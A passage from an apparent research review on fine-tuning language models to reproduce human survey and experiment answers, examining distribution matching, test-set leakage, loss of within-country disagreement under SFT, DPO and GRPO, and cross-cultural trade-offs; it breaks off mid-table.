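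Two of their side experiments help explain the results on the World Values Survey. In the first, they trained the chat version of Llama 2 7B. Before training, its distance on the Pew questions was 0.308, far worse than giving every option the same probability, because it put most of its probability on a single letter. After training, its distance was 0.109, close to the base model's 0.106. Comparing results before and after training can therefore make survey training look about three times as effective on a chat model as on its base version.

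The second side experiment compared training targets. Training Llama 2 7B on only the most common answer to each question reduced the distance from 0.173 to 0.163. Repeating each answer in proportion to its share of respondents reduced it to 0.107, and training on the full distribution reduced it to 0.106. So a model can learn the spread of opinion in either of these last two ways, but not from a single answer per question. CultureLLM also trains on single answers, which may help explain why its method had no average benefit in the experiment by da Silva and colleagues.

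Suh and colleagues also tested whether the group in the prompt affected their models' answers. Among people, opinions differ more between groups that are further apart in education. The untrained Llama 2 7B did not reproduce this pattern, but the trained model did, even though its training data covered only two of the six education groups. On age groups, which the training data never mentioned, training closed about 45 percent of the gap between the untrained model and a human resample, roughly the same as for the groups in the training data. These results are better evidence of group-specific learning than the small effect of country names on new questions. One possible reason for the difference is that SubPOP has about twenty times as many training questions.

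Experiments are a harder test than opinion polls because the answers depend on what participants have just read or seen. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 American experiments. They trained models on individual answers from 170 of the experiments and tested them on the other 40. For Qwen2.5 14B, the average Wasserstein distance fell from 0.205 to 0.151, an improvement of 26 percent.

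However, the untrained model's predicted distributions were no better than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.203. Asking the untrained model to reason before answering improved its score to 0.166. The trained model still did better than that, and better than GPT-4o, which scored 0.174 with a plain prompt and 0.161 with five examples. A resample of the human participants would have scored 0.125, so the trained model closed a good part of the remaining gap.

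The same training made the model worse at predicting individuals, and its accuracy with partial credit fell from 72.9 to 69.5 percent. Again, varying its answers as people do lowered the model's accuracy score. Direct preference optimization raised accuracy to 74.0 percent but reduced the distance only to 0.181. Researchers should probably train models differently depending on whether they want to predict a population or a person.

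### The same question in another year

The General Social Survey has run since 1972, but most of its questions appear in only some years. Kim and Lee (2023), in *AI-Augmented Surveys*, tried to predict the missing answers. They used a language model, such as the 7-billion-parameter Alpaca, only to turn the text of each question into a vector. A smaller network combined this vector with one for the respondent and one for the year to predict whether that person would agree. They trained only the smaller network, not the language model, so this is fine-tuning in a looser sense than in the other studies.

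The model did well at retrodiction, their term for predicting answers to a question in a year when the survey left it out. It did only modestly well at predicting answers to a question that the survey has never included.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) reports the retrodiction result as an AUC of 0.86. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen person who agrees higher than a randomly chosen person who disagrees, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

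The two tasks differ in what the network has already seen. In retrodiction, it has other people's answers to the same question from other years, so it only has to estimate how opinion had moved and where this respondent stood. For a question nobody has asked, it has to rely on the wording and the respondent's other opinions. Other studies unintentionally blur this distinction because their "new" questions are not entirely new.

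### How overfitting can hide

Questionnaires contain similar questions, so a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. For example, the 19 justifiability items in the World Values Survey share the same wording and scale. If divorce is in the training set and abortion is in the test set, a model that has learned how each respondent feels about divorce has strong evidence of how they feel about abortion. Cao and colleagues avoided much of this problem by holding out whole consecutive sections of the questionnaire.

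Results from Kolluri and colleagues illustrate how much a familiar question helps. They held out whole studies and, in separate tests, a quarter of the experimental conditions or a quarter of the outcome questions from studies that were otherwise in the training data. The table shows the lowest distance from supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B. For the held-out conditions and outcome questions, the training answers came with explanations written by GPT-4o mini.

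| What was new | Untrained | Trained | Equal probability for every answer | Human resample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | 0.219 | 0.063 | 0.180 | 0.090 |
| Outcome questions | 0.224 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.086 |
| Whole studies | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.125 |

On experimental conditions it had not seen, the trained model came closer to the human answers than a resample of those answers did. There is reason to be suspicious of this result. An experiment typically asks several groups of people the same outcome question after each group has read a different text. When one group is held out for testing, the other groups' answers to that question stay in the training data. If the texts changed opinions only a little, the model could do very well by repeating those answers.

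Kolluri and colleagues suggest instead that language models can predict how a treatment shifts opinion but get the baseline wrong, and that training on the other groups supplies that baseline. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that the 71 percent improvement on new conditions would not carry over to a new study. One could separate them by comparing the model with a rule that copies the other groups' answers.

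SubPOP has a milder version of this problem. Suh and colleagues compared the embeddings of their training questions with those of the Pew test questions and found that some pairs had the same meaning. A cosine similarity threshold of 0.87 caught all of them. They do not say whether they removed these pairs.

Duplicates are unlikely to explain most of the gain, since it was just as large on the General Social Survey, which has its own questionnaire. The results by topic are mixed. With Llama 2 7B, training reduced the distance by 67 percent on a Pew survey about trust in science, but by only 24 percent on one about guns, a subject with no survey of its own in the training data. However, the distance also fell by only 31 percent on a survey about gender and leadership, even though the training data includes one with the same title.

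Personas can also leak answers. Ziaei trained models on 15 World Values Survey questions and tested them on six others, with a persona for each real respondent. The personas included phrases such as "strongly traditional", which came from two indices calculated from survey answers. One index included the respondent's answers to two of the six test questions, on whether men make better political leaders and whether homosexuality is justifiable. For those two questions, the prompt therefore contained partial information about the answer.

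Ziaei measured how much this mattered by starting with a simple baseline, which guessed the most common answer in a respondent's country. Adding the persona's level on that index made the guesses 7.0 points more accurate for the question about political leaders and 1.7 points for the one about homosexuality, but only 0.1 points for a question outside the index. Some of the 7.0-point gain may be legitimate, since people's values are correlated, but that part can't be separated from the leak.

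Training helped less when those two questions were excluded. It raised the accuracy of Tulu 3 70B, an open model from 2024, by 8.2 points on all six questions but by 5.5 points on the other four, from 58.7 to 64.2 percent. GPT-4o, without this training, scored 61.4 percent on those four. Two of the four also closely resemble questions in the training set. One is about the importance of family, and the training set has a question about the importance of friends. The other is about whether wife-beating is justifiable, and the training set has the same question about divorce.

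The simplest check is to compare the model with a rule that ignores the respondent. On all six of Ziaei's questions, the trained Tulu model scored 57.9 percent, while always giving the most common answer to each question would have scored 52.6 percent. The model therefore learned more than the most common answers, but much less than a comparison with random guessing would suggest. Without an equivalent figure for the four cleaner questions, we can't tell how much of this advantage remains on them. Kolluri and colleagues compare their accuracy scores with random guessing, which scores 61.2 percent when partial credit is given. Always giving the middle answer would probably score considerably higher.

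Under these checks, trained models improve most reliably at predicting how a population's answers are distributed over the options. This improvement appears on new topics, in whole experiments that the model has never seen, and in surveys by other organizations. It is largest for models that began by putting almost all their probability on one answer, and it requires training data that preserves disagreement. The improvement in predicting individuals' answers is smaller and less certain. Country-specific knowledge also carries over to new questions, but in the one experiment that isolated it, it accounted for a tenth of the total effect for an instruction-tuned model.

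### From questionnaires to quarrels and games

Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, asked whether training on survey-style ratings changes a model's judgments in other settings. They wrote 594 short statements expressing the ten basic values in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as security, achievement and conformity, and used no data from any country. They asked three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate how much each statement motivated them, from 1 to 6. They then trained a LoRA adapter for each value, setting the target rating for that value to 1 and keeping the model's original ratings for the others.

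Unlike most cultural studies, this one has a control. The team trained another adapter on the same prompts with the ratings unchanged. Both adapters had equal practice with the format, so a difference between them must come from the changed ratings.

On new statements about the chosen value, the models' ratings fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points, while their ratings for other values moved by 0.2 to 0.6. The effect of training clearly carried over to new questions within a familiar topic.

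The harder test used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one example, someone who has just got out of debt refuses to lend money to a struggling friend. A judge who values security highly would side with the poster, and one who doesn't might side with the friend. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value at stake and the verdict that value favored. Two people checked a tenth of these labels and mostly found them reasonable.

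The score is the probability that moves toward the verdict expected of someone who cares little about the value, minus any that moves toward the opposite verdict. A percentage point that moves directly from one verdict to the other therefore counts twice. The average gains were 5.1 for Falcon3 7B, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.5 for Qwen3 8B, so even Qwen's result could mean a shift of only about nine percentage points. Security alone accounted for more than half of Qwen's gain, and without that value its average would be about 9.5.

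Training the models to rate abstract statements also changed how they judged particular quarrels. The effect was significant in all three models for five of the seven values that had enough posts to test. Training that raised a value's rating to 6 had a weaker effect than training that lowered it, perhaps because the models already rated most values highly.

The team also tested the models on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which a model earns points by reaching goals and can behave badly along the way. Models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points in all three cases, as expected. Training them to care less about power had no consistent effect. The survey statements described power mostly as authority, wealth and reputation, whereas the games record harmful attempts to gain it, so the training did not quite match what the games measure.

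Conformity was the clearest failure. The models' ratings for it fell as intended, but their judgments of Reddit disputes moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three cases. Nie and colleagues noticed that most of the conformity statements were about following rules and showing restraint, while statements about other values described actions a person might take. When GPT-4o rewrote the conformity statements in more active language, the gains became positive but remained small, at 2.0 to 3.6. Rewriting the statements for three other values in less active language weakened their effect in every model, and Qwen's result for universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

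The phrasing of the training statements can affect whether a change in survey answers carries over to other behavior, even when the value and the ratings stay the same. Nie and colleagues could rewrite their statements freely because they had chosen the target ratings themselves. A team that trains on the World Values Survey has less freedom, because the respondents answered the original wording and nobody knows how they would have answered a livelier version.

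## Does the training erase disagreement within a country?

Three papers from September 2026 report conflicting results. Ziaei and, separately, Zhang and colleagues trained models on answers to the World Values Survey and found that the simulated respondents then agreed with each other far more than real people do. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, also trained models on that survey, but found that disagreement moved close to the human level. Much of the conflict comes from what the training rewards and whether the researchers consider the probabilities a model assigns to all the answers or only its most probable answer.

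### What each training target rewards

In the earlier four-point question, 40 percent of people answer 1, 30 percent answer 2, 20 percent answer 3 and 10 percent answer 4. The table lists what the best possible model would do under each training target if nothing in the personas helped predict who gives which answer.

| Training target | Answers of the best possible model |
|---|---|
| The most common answer as the only label | Always 1 |
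| One point for matching a respondent's answer | Always 1 |
| A reward proportional to the answer's popularity | Always 1 |
| The smallest squared error | Always 2 |
| DPO on pairs of respondents' answers | 1 about 97 percent of the time |
| Cross-entropy on every respondent's answer | 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the human proportions |

With an exact-match reward, a model's average reward is its accuracy. Always giving the same one of the four answers yields an average reward of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 or 0.10, depending on the answer. A model that mixes answers gets a weighted average of these values, which can't exceed 0.40. A model that exactly reproduces the population's distribution of answers gets only 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1² = 0.30.

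Rewarding answers for their popularity doesn't preserve the distribution of answers. In Ziaei's version, the reward for an answer is its share of respondents divided by the largest share, so the four answers earn 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. These are the average exact-match rewards divided by 0.4, so the best strategy is still to always give the most common answer. The reward is less noisy than exact match because it no longer depends on which respondent is drawn.

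*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) points out that if training only maximizes a reward and one output scores highest, the best model puts all its probability on that output. Reinforcement learning usually adds a penalty for drifting from the starting model, but a weak penalty may do little to prevent this. In small simulations in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026), variety almost disappeared under a weak penalty with all eight starting models.

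Squared error rewards guessing the average answer. Always guessing 2 gives an average squared error of 1.0, while always guessing 1 gives 2.0, even though more people answer 1 than 2.

Supervised fine-tuning on individual answers uses cross-entropy loss, −Σ p log q, where p is the share of people who chose an option and q is the model's probability for it. The loss is 1.28 if the model matches the human shares, but 2.78 if it puts 97 percent on answer 1 and 1 percent on each of the others. The loss therefore penalizes the overconfidence that the exact-match reward encourages.

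The effect of DPO depends on how researchers build the pairs. Ziaei followed a recipe from Kolluri and colleagues, in which the preferred answer is a respondent's own and the rejected one is a different answer that someone else gave to the same question. In the worked example, answer 1 is preferred in 60 percent of the pairs that match it with answer 4, odds of 1.5 to 1. At its optimum, DPO multiplies the model's original odds of giving answer 1 rather than answer 4 by 1.5 to the power 1/β, where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Ziaei used a β of 0.05, so the power is 20 and the multiplier is about 3,300.

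A model that started by giving each answer exactly as often as people did would end up answering 1 about 97 percent of the time. Ziaei's models made only one pass through the data and may have stopped well short of this, but more data would not have removed the pressure toward 1, because the training objective itself produces it. Skobelev and colleagues distinguish this kind of error from errors that shrink as the training set grows.

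Ziaei explains the loss of spread differently, arguing that when a persona doesn't determine a respondent's answer, cross-entropy training converges to the average answer for that persona, and these averages vary less than individual answers do. This would be right for training on squared error, but the worked example contradicts it for cross-entropy. The average answer there is 2, and a model that always answers 2 has infinite cross-entropy loss because it gives no probability to the answers that 70 percent of people chose.

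Even after perfect cross-entropy training, the spread of answers can disappear if researchers use greedy decoding, which always picks the model's most probable answer. For example, a model that has learned shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent for answers 1 to 4 will then answer 1 for everyone. Its dispersion retention is 0 under greedy decoding but 1 under ordinary sampling with the same weights.

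### More accurate and less varied

Ziaei tested models on the six held-out questions mentioned earlier, using 10,000 respondent-question pairs from 12 countries. The main results all use greedy decoding. The table gives the Wasserstein distance in steps along the answer scale, without dividing by the length of the scale.

| Model | Accuracy | Wasserstein distance | Dispersion retention |
|---|---|---|---|
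| Tulu 3 70B before survey training | 49.7% | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After DPO | 57.9% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B before survey training | 38.4% | 1.01 | 0.73 |
| After SFT | 52.9% | 0.89 | 0.68 |
| After DPO | 53.0% | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| After GRPO, exact-match reward | 38.6% | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| After GRPO, popularity reward | 47.5% | 0.84 | 0.21 |

The trained Tulu model was the most accurate of the sixteen models in the study, but it kept half of the spread in human answers. It kept 11 percent for Nigeria and 16 percent for Ethiopia, compared with 70 to 87 percent for Australia, Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States. Its Wasserstein distance still improved because its answers moved closer to the human answers on the scale, even as they bunched together. Ziaei calls the bunching "consensus collapse" and notes that it does not mean the distributions became worse overall.

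The GRPO results fit the derivation well. The exact-match reward, which also subtracted up to one point for a wrong answer depending on how far off it was, left the model almost unchanged. Ziaei suggests that this reward was too noisy, since two people with the same persona often answer differently. The popularity reward removed that noise, and the model lost most of the remaining spread in its answers. Both rewards favor giving everyone the same answer, but only the popularity reward was clear enough for the model to learn to do so.

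DPO also reduced the spread more than SFT did, as the derivation predicts. *PLURAL* (2026) found a similar difference in variation between countries. Models trained with DPO preserved about 18 percent of the variation among the real country profiles, compared with 30 percent for SFT. Cross-entropy doesn't explain why SFT lost so much of the variation between countries, but the training targeted national averages, so it didn't reward preserving disagreement within a country.

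### Losses before any survey training

Tulu had already lost much of its spread when Ziaei began. It is built on Llama 3.1 70B. The base version of Llama, trained only to continue text, had a dispersion retention of 1.22. After general instruction tuning with no special survey data, retention was 0.59 and accuracy had risen by less than a point. Retention was still about 0.6 after two more stages of general training.

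The gap between Western and non-Western countries also appeared during instruction tuning. The base model's retention was 1.21 for the five Western countries and 1.22 for the other seven. Instruction tuning reduced these to 0.81 and 0.43, and the final survey training reduced them to 0.76 and 0.33. Ziaei suspects that the models saw less text about the non-Western countries but did not measure this. The gap was much smaller in Qwen 3.5 9B, where it never exceeded 0.08.

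The base model's answers varied more than people's, so some of its spread must have been noise. Yet its Wasserstein distance of 0.52 was the lowest of any model in the study, including those trained on the survey. A team that wants a simulated population may do better to start from a base model than to correct one already trained as a helpful assistant.

To check whether greedy decoding had caused the collapse, Ziaei also sampled answers from the two DPO models at temperature 1, a setting that draws answers with the model's own probabilities. Only 3.7 percent of Tulu's answers changed, and its retention rose from 0.50 to 0.51. For Qwen, 7.1 percent changed and retention rose from 0.62 to 0.65. Both models had therefore put nearly all their probability on one answer. Ziaei did not repeat the test on the SFT model, which is the one whose spread sampling might restore, according to the derivation.

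The clearest case of collapse is the ten-point question about whether a man can ever be justified in beating his wife, where 1 means "never". The trained Tulu model answered 1 for all 1,544 respondents. The respondents' own answers averaged 3.44 in Kenya, 2.31 in Bangladesh and 2.23 in Nigeria. GPT-4o also answered 1 every time, and Ziaei attributes this to training that favors socially acceptable answers.

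That is plausible, but always answering 1 was also right 79 percent of the time. A model trained for accuracy would have settled on 1 even if it had no information about what is socially acceptable. After the same DPO training, Qwen still gave the full spread of answers to this question and was right only 63 percent of the time.

Ziaei also tried to estimate how much of the spread in human answers could be predicted from the personas. In 462,000 survey records, predicting the average answer for each persona would keep about 31 percent of that spread. Tulu's spread fell below its expected level for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, and Ziaei concludes that the model didn't use information the personas contained. This doesn't follow for a model that gives the most likely answer. If 70 percent of one group of Nigerians and 50 percent of another choose 1, the groups' averages will probably differ,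 but the most likely answer is 1 for both.

### Six models with one answer for nearly everyone

Zhang and colleagues report a much larger loss of diversity from supervised fine-tuning alone. They trained six models of 4 to 9 billion parameters on answers from 20 people in each of 14 countries, then had the models imitate 80 other people from each country. They scored diversity by comparing pairs of personas from different countries, from 0 if the two always answer alike to 100 if they always disagree completely.

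| Model | Diversity, before → after | Options used per question | Answers matching the most common human choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 17.5 → 5.7 | 2.48 → 1.07 | 40.9% → 47.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.6 → 10.0 | 2.06 → 1.51 | 40.8% → 57.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5 → 3.9 | 2.31 → 1.65 | 41.6% → 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 31.2 → 5.1 | 2.66 → 1.06 | 40.6% → 55.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 21.3 → 10.0 | 2.39 → 1.42 | 38.5% → 52.3% |
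| Mistral 7B | 26.9 → 5.7 | 2.64 → 1.19 | 40.2% → 54.8% |
| People | 37.9 | 3.61 | 50.0% |

A second set of models, trained without data from the United States and Australia, had diversity scores between 0.5 and 10.6.

The diversity score doesn't directly measure disagreement within a country, because it only compares people from different countries. But after training, several of the models used barely more than one option per question, so their simulated Nigerians must have agreed with each other as well as with their simulated Russians. Zhang and colleagues go too far when they say that a score below 11 means personas give identical answers more than 90 percent of the time. Two neighboring answers on a four-point scale count as only a third of a full disagreement, so a score of 10 could mean that 30 percent of pairs gave neighboring answers and 70 percent gave identical ones.

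Alignment rose in every model, by between 1.7 and 11.9 points, but the trade-off between alignment and diversity is partly built into the way the study measures alignment. The score gives partial credit for matching an individual respondent, so in the worked example, giving everyone the same answer scored higher than reproducing the population's range of answers. In the study, an average disagreement of 37.9 between people from different countries means an average agreement of 62.1. A model that drew its answers from each country's real distribution would probably score only somewhat higher than that, since people in one country also disagree. Mistral, trained without the two Western countries, scored 69.9.

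The trained models matched the most popular answer only 48 to 58 percent of the time. This casts doubt on Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the models had anchored to the majority, since a model that always gave the most popular answer should match it close to 100 percent of the time. Gemma 2 settled on a single answer to nearly every question, but for about half of them that answer was not the most popular one.

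When asked about people of another nationality, 53.8 percent of people said they trust them somewhat, and 26.9 percent said they do not trust them very much. Nearly all the trained models answered "not very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this answer is a safe choice because it is close to most human answers. On religious attendance, one version of Qwen3 mostly gave an answer that only 6 percent of people chose.

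The training set may have contributed to these errors. Zhang and colleagues deliberately chose respondents with varied answers so that the set would not follow a single pattern, and this could have changed which answer was the most common.

They also warn that training marginalizes minorities, citing results for the group of Nigerians that the models matched worst, but the evidence is mixed. With the full training set, alignment with this group fell sharply for Qwen2.5 (from 51.5 to 37.6) and Llama 3.1, barely changed for Llama 3, and rose for the other three models. Alignment fell for all six models only when the training set left out Americans and Australians, which the influence of Western data does not easily explain.

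### Why did supervised fine-tuning do so much more damage in one study?

Qwen 3.5's dispersion retention fell by only 0.05 in Ziaei's SFT experiment, while the models in the study by Zhang and colleagues lost more than half of their diversity. The two studies used different measures, but not different enough to explain the gap. It more likely arose because Zhang and colleagues tested the models on the same 31 survey topics used in training, holding out only the respondents.

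A model trained on a question learns which answer is most probable, and greedy decoding then produces that answer for almost everyone. The personas can do little to change this, because Zhang and colleagues describe people by traits such as age, sex and social class, which predict opinions poorly. Suppose young people choose answers 1 to 4 in shares of 45, 30, 15 and 10 percent, and old people in shares of 38, 30, 20 and 12 percent. A model that learns both distributions perfectly will still give answer 1 for both groups. Before training, the model might have varied its answers more because it exaggerated the difference between young and old.

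Ziaei's models had not seen the test questions, so they could not default to one memorized answer. Their personas also described people's values, which gave the models a better basis for varying their answers between respondents.

The experiment by Skobelev and colleagues supports this explanation. They too tested models on the questions used in training and described people only by demographic traits, but they examined the probabilities of all answer options instead of taking the most probable one.

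| | Ziaei, SFT only | Zhang and colleagues | Skobelev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions | New | Same as in training | Same as in training |
| Persona | Values, religion and demographic traits | Demographic traits | Demographic traits |
| What counts as the answer | The most probable option | The most probable option | The probabilities of all options |
| Result of training | Small loss of spread | Large loss of diversity | Close to human spread |

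Skobelev and colleagues measure how often two independent answers to the same question match. In the worked example, two randomly chosen people agree 30 percent of the time, while a model that always answers 1 gives matching answers every time. The model's rate divided by the human rate is 3.3. A ratio of 1 would mean that the model's answers match each other as often as people's answers do.

They trained two Gemma and two Qwen models, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on individual answers to 53 World Values Survey questions in 22 countries, and separately on two American surveys. Before training, the median ratio on the World Values Survey was 1.04 for the smaller Qwen model and between 2.02 and 2.92 for the others. Beyond roughly 3,000 training examples, all the models stayed within 10 percent of 1 on all three surveys. After full training, the medians for respondents kept out of training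 were between 1.01 and 1.05. The models also moved closer to the right answers, with the median share of probability on the wrong options falling to between 6 and 11 percent.

Small training sets could make things worse. The smaller Qwen model, which started close to the human level, rose to a ratio of 1.39 on the World Values Survey and 2.22 on the General Social Survey before recovering. A small training set probably doesn't explain the collapse in the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used 24,324 examples, although those included three wordings of each question.

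Skobelev and colleagues also proved that the two agreement rates differ by at most the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human and model distributions. If the divergence is 0.01, the rates differ by at most 0.1, so the model's rate in the worked example would be between 0.2 and 0.4. If cross-entropy training reduces the divergence to zero, it must therefore restore the human level of agreement. The theorem doesn't guarantee success on new questions, and the survey experiment didn't test the model on any.

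Greedy decoding explains why the trained models gave everyone the same answer, but not why that answer was so often unpopular. Two possible causes are the choice of training respondents and overly aggressive training. Measuring the probabilities that the same trained models assign to each option would show how much disagreement they kept.

### Is a shortage of dimensions to blame?

Zhang and colleagues propose a deeper cause. Earlier research suggests that neural networks tend toward simple solutions, in which their internal representations vary along only a few directions. These representations have low rank, like the small matrices in a LoRA adapter. Zhang and colleagues argue that the original training uses up most of a model's capacity, so fine-tuning has to represent every culture in the narrow space that remains, where dominant opinions displace rarer ones.

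As evidence, the researchers recorded the 100 most active neurons in each layer for every survey question and pooled them across questions. In most cases, fewer than 10 percent of a model's original pool remained after training. Other neurons joined the pool, but usually fewer than half as many as it had originally held, and only about a quarter as many in Qwen2.5.

Training clearly changed a lot inside these models, but the measurement can't show that limited capacity made the answers more uniform. A model that gives everyone the same answer may well use fewer neurons because its task is simpler. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare this training with fine-tuning on unrelated material, such as arithmetic, which might have replaced just as many neurons. They describe their analysis as an interpretation, not a rigorous causal test.

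Skobelev and colleagues brought disagreement close to the human level with LoRA adapters of rank 16, which changed less than 1 percent of each model's parameters. This isn't surprising, because the model needs only suitable probabilities for a few answer letters, not a separate set of neurons for each opinion. Low rank therefore doesn't force a country's simulated population into agreement, though it might still limit how many differences between countries and social groups a model can learn.

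### Putting the disagreement back

For a model trained with cross-entropy, the obvious remedy is to sample its answers at temperature 1. This didn't work for the DPO models, and Ziaei did not try higher temperatures. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* explains that higher temperatures can create a new problem on ordered scales, because they move the average answer toward the middle as they flatten the distribution. Temperature T changes each probability p to p^(1/T), rescaled so that the total is 1. If a model gives four answers, scored 1 to 4, probabilities of 80, 15, 4 and 1 percent, its average answer is 1.26, and a temperature of 2 raises it to 1.69.

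The team multiplies each flattened probability by exp(b × r), where r is the number of the answer, and chooses b so that the average stays the same. They set the temperature using other survey questions. In tests on prompted models without survey training, the spread of answers came much closer to the human spread. The correction preserves the model's average even when that average is wrong.

Giving a model more information about each respondent may do more to vary its answers than raising the temperature. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3.8 27B on a questionnaire with five answer options. It measured variety by entropy, which is 0 bits if every answer is the same and 2.32 if all five are equally common. The real answers had an entropy of 2.20. Without a persona, the models reached only 1.24.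 Telling them how a respondent had answered another questionnaire raised this to 2.01, and raising the temperature never came close to that.

The models without a persona put 60 percent of their answers on the midpoint, split the rest between the two ends of the scale, and never used the options in between. The variance of their answers was still comparable to that in the other conditions, so a measure based on standard deviation, such as dispersion retention, could easily miss this kind of failure.

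Ziaei had the trained Tulu model answer for 95 percent of respondents and the untrained Qwen model answer for the other 5 percent. On the four fifths of the test pairs reserved for this comparison, dispersion retention rose from 0.51 to 0.62 and the Wasserstein distance fell slightly, from 0.54 to 0.51. Accuracy fell by 1.3 points. Nigeria's retention rose from 0.13 to 0.36, and Ziaei takes the remaining gap as a sign that the collapse goes deeper than the model's outputs.

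Replacing 5 percent of a model's answers is a weak repair, because a few stray answers can greatly raise a standard deviation. In the worked example, if a model always answers 1 and the researchers change 5 percent of its answers to 4, dispersion retention rises from 0 to 0.65, although the simulated population still contains no one who answers 2 or 3. The failure to restore Nigeria's spread is also weak evidence of how deep the problem goes, because 95 percent of the answers still came from the collapsed model.

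GPT-4o reproduced the spread of answers better when Ziaei asked it for the whole distribution and then drew each respondent's answer from it. On the question about wife-beating, retention rose from 0 to 1.02. But over all six questions it rose from 0.61 to 1.34, which is too much spread, and on the importance of family it reached 2.02. Accuracy fell from 51.2 to 39.5 percent, though some of that drop is unavoidable with sampling. No one has tried this prompt on the models that Ziaei trained on the survey.

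Changing the reward addresses the cause more directly. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, reward an answer according to how much the model underuses it. For questions without an ordered scale, the reward is the share of people in a demographic group who gave the answer, minus a running estimate of the model's own share. If the model gives answer 1 in 95 percent of cases and 40 percent of people give it, giving it again earns −0.55. Once the shares match, every answer earns 0 and the reward no longer shifts the model's answers.

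They added this to an exact-match reward and used GRPO to train Qwen3 4B on American opinion polls. The table compares the combined reward with the exact-match reward alone and with training directly on the answer distributions, as Suh and colleagues had done. All figures are for questions the models had not seen. The divergence measures how far the model's answers are from the human distributions. The last column is the correlation between how demographic groups differ from the overall population in the model's answers and how they differ in reality.

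| Training | Accuracy | Divergence (lower is better) | Correlation of group differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.5% | 0.120 | 0.231 |
| Exact-match reward | 53.5% | 0.103 | 0.310 |
| Both rewards | 53.1% | 0.088 | 0.328 |
| Answer distributions | 45.9% | 0.031 | 0.062 |

The combined reward modestly improved the distributions with almost no loss of accuracy. Training on the distributions themselves produced a much closer match but largely erased the differences between groups. A model can apparently restore disagreement within a country by giving everyone the same set of probabilities, so that answers vary within each age group but young and old respondents don't differ as groups. These results come from only one small model, and Suh and colleagues found that similar training improved some group differences.

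Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, propose a simpler correction. They divide each reward by the model's current probability of giving that answer, so answers the model already gives often earn less. The paper proves that an idealized version of this training has a resting point where the model gives each answer in proportion to its reward. With Ziaei's popularity reward, a model that always answered 1 would instead give the four answers 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of the time. The method was tested on grid puzzles, reasoning tasks and molecule design, so its effect on survey training is unknown.

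### When does the lost disagreement matter?

People in the same country often disagree in these surveys. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), 56.8 percent of the question–country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of cross-national survey questions, have no clear majority answer. In the United States, nearly half of the World Values Survey questions have an entropy above 1.0, according to *DVMap* (2026). On what seems to be the same scale, the entropy of an even three-way split is 1.1, and that of the worked example is 1.28.

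A simulated population that lacks this variation can be badly misleading. For example, a charity planning a campaign against domestic violence in Kenya would wrongly conclude from the trained Tulu model's answers that no one there needs persuading.

A person who asks for advice gets one reply, which can't vary the way a country's survey answers do. Sampling replies from those answers would not make them more representative in any useful sense, because if a tenth of respondents chose answer 4, a tenth of users would get it regardless of their situation. On a contested question, describing the disagreement would be more helpful. A model that is supposed to adapt to its users could still be worse if it lost the ability to distinguish between people. But it is not a flaw if a model always tells Kenyan users that a man may never beat his wife.

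## Does a better fit for one culture worsen the fit for others, and do separate adapters help?

A model uses the same weights whether it is answering as a Kenyan, as a German or as nobody in particular, so training it to imitate one of them may change its other answers. Ramezani and Xu (2023), in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, saw an early sign of this in the smallest version of GPT-2 (117 million parameters). They turned each respondent's answer to the survey's 19 justifiability items, across 55 countries, into a training sentence of the form "A person in [country] believes [topic] is [rating]". They scored the model by giving it phrases such as "In Egypt getting a divorce is" and comparing the probabilities of opposite endings, such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable".

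Training raised the correlation between the model's scores and the countries' average ratings from 0.27 to 0.83 on country-topic pairs that were not in the training data. The correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.76 on 11 new countries, and from 0.29 to 0.51 on four new topics. These correlations are calculated across topics as well as countries, so a model can do well just by learning that people everywhere condemn stealing more than divorce.

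The same training made GPT-2 worse on a second test, which compared its output with 234 English speakers' ratings of 100 actions. When the prompt named no country, the correlation fell from 0.80 to about 0.71. Ramezani and Xu describe a trade-off between accuracy on the norms of many cultures and accuracy on English-speaking ones. But only about half of the raters came from North America and Europe. The list also mostly contains norms that few people anywhere dispute, such as not killing people, so getting worse at them is not a shift from American opinion toward Nigerian opinion. When the prompt did name a country, the trained GPT-2 beat the untrained models for every group of countries, including rich Western ones. It seems to have got worse mainly on prompts that name no country, perhaps because every training sentence named one.

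AlKhamissi and colleagues found what looks more like a real trade-off. They tested Llama 2 13B Chat (2023) and AceGPT, a version of it that another team had trained further on Arabic and English text. The table shows how often each model's answers matched those of real respondents, averaged over Arabic and English prompts.

| | Llama 2 13B Chat | AceGPT 13B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt, exact match | 24.5% | 29.7% |
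| Egypt, with partial credit | 46.3% | 47.8% |
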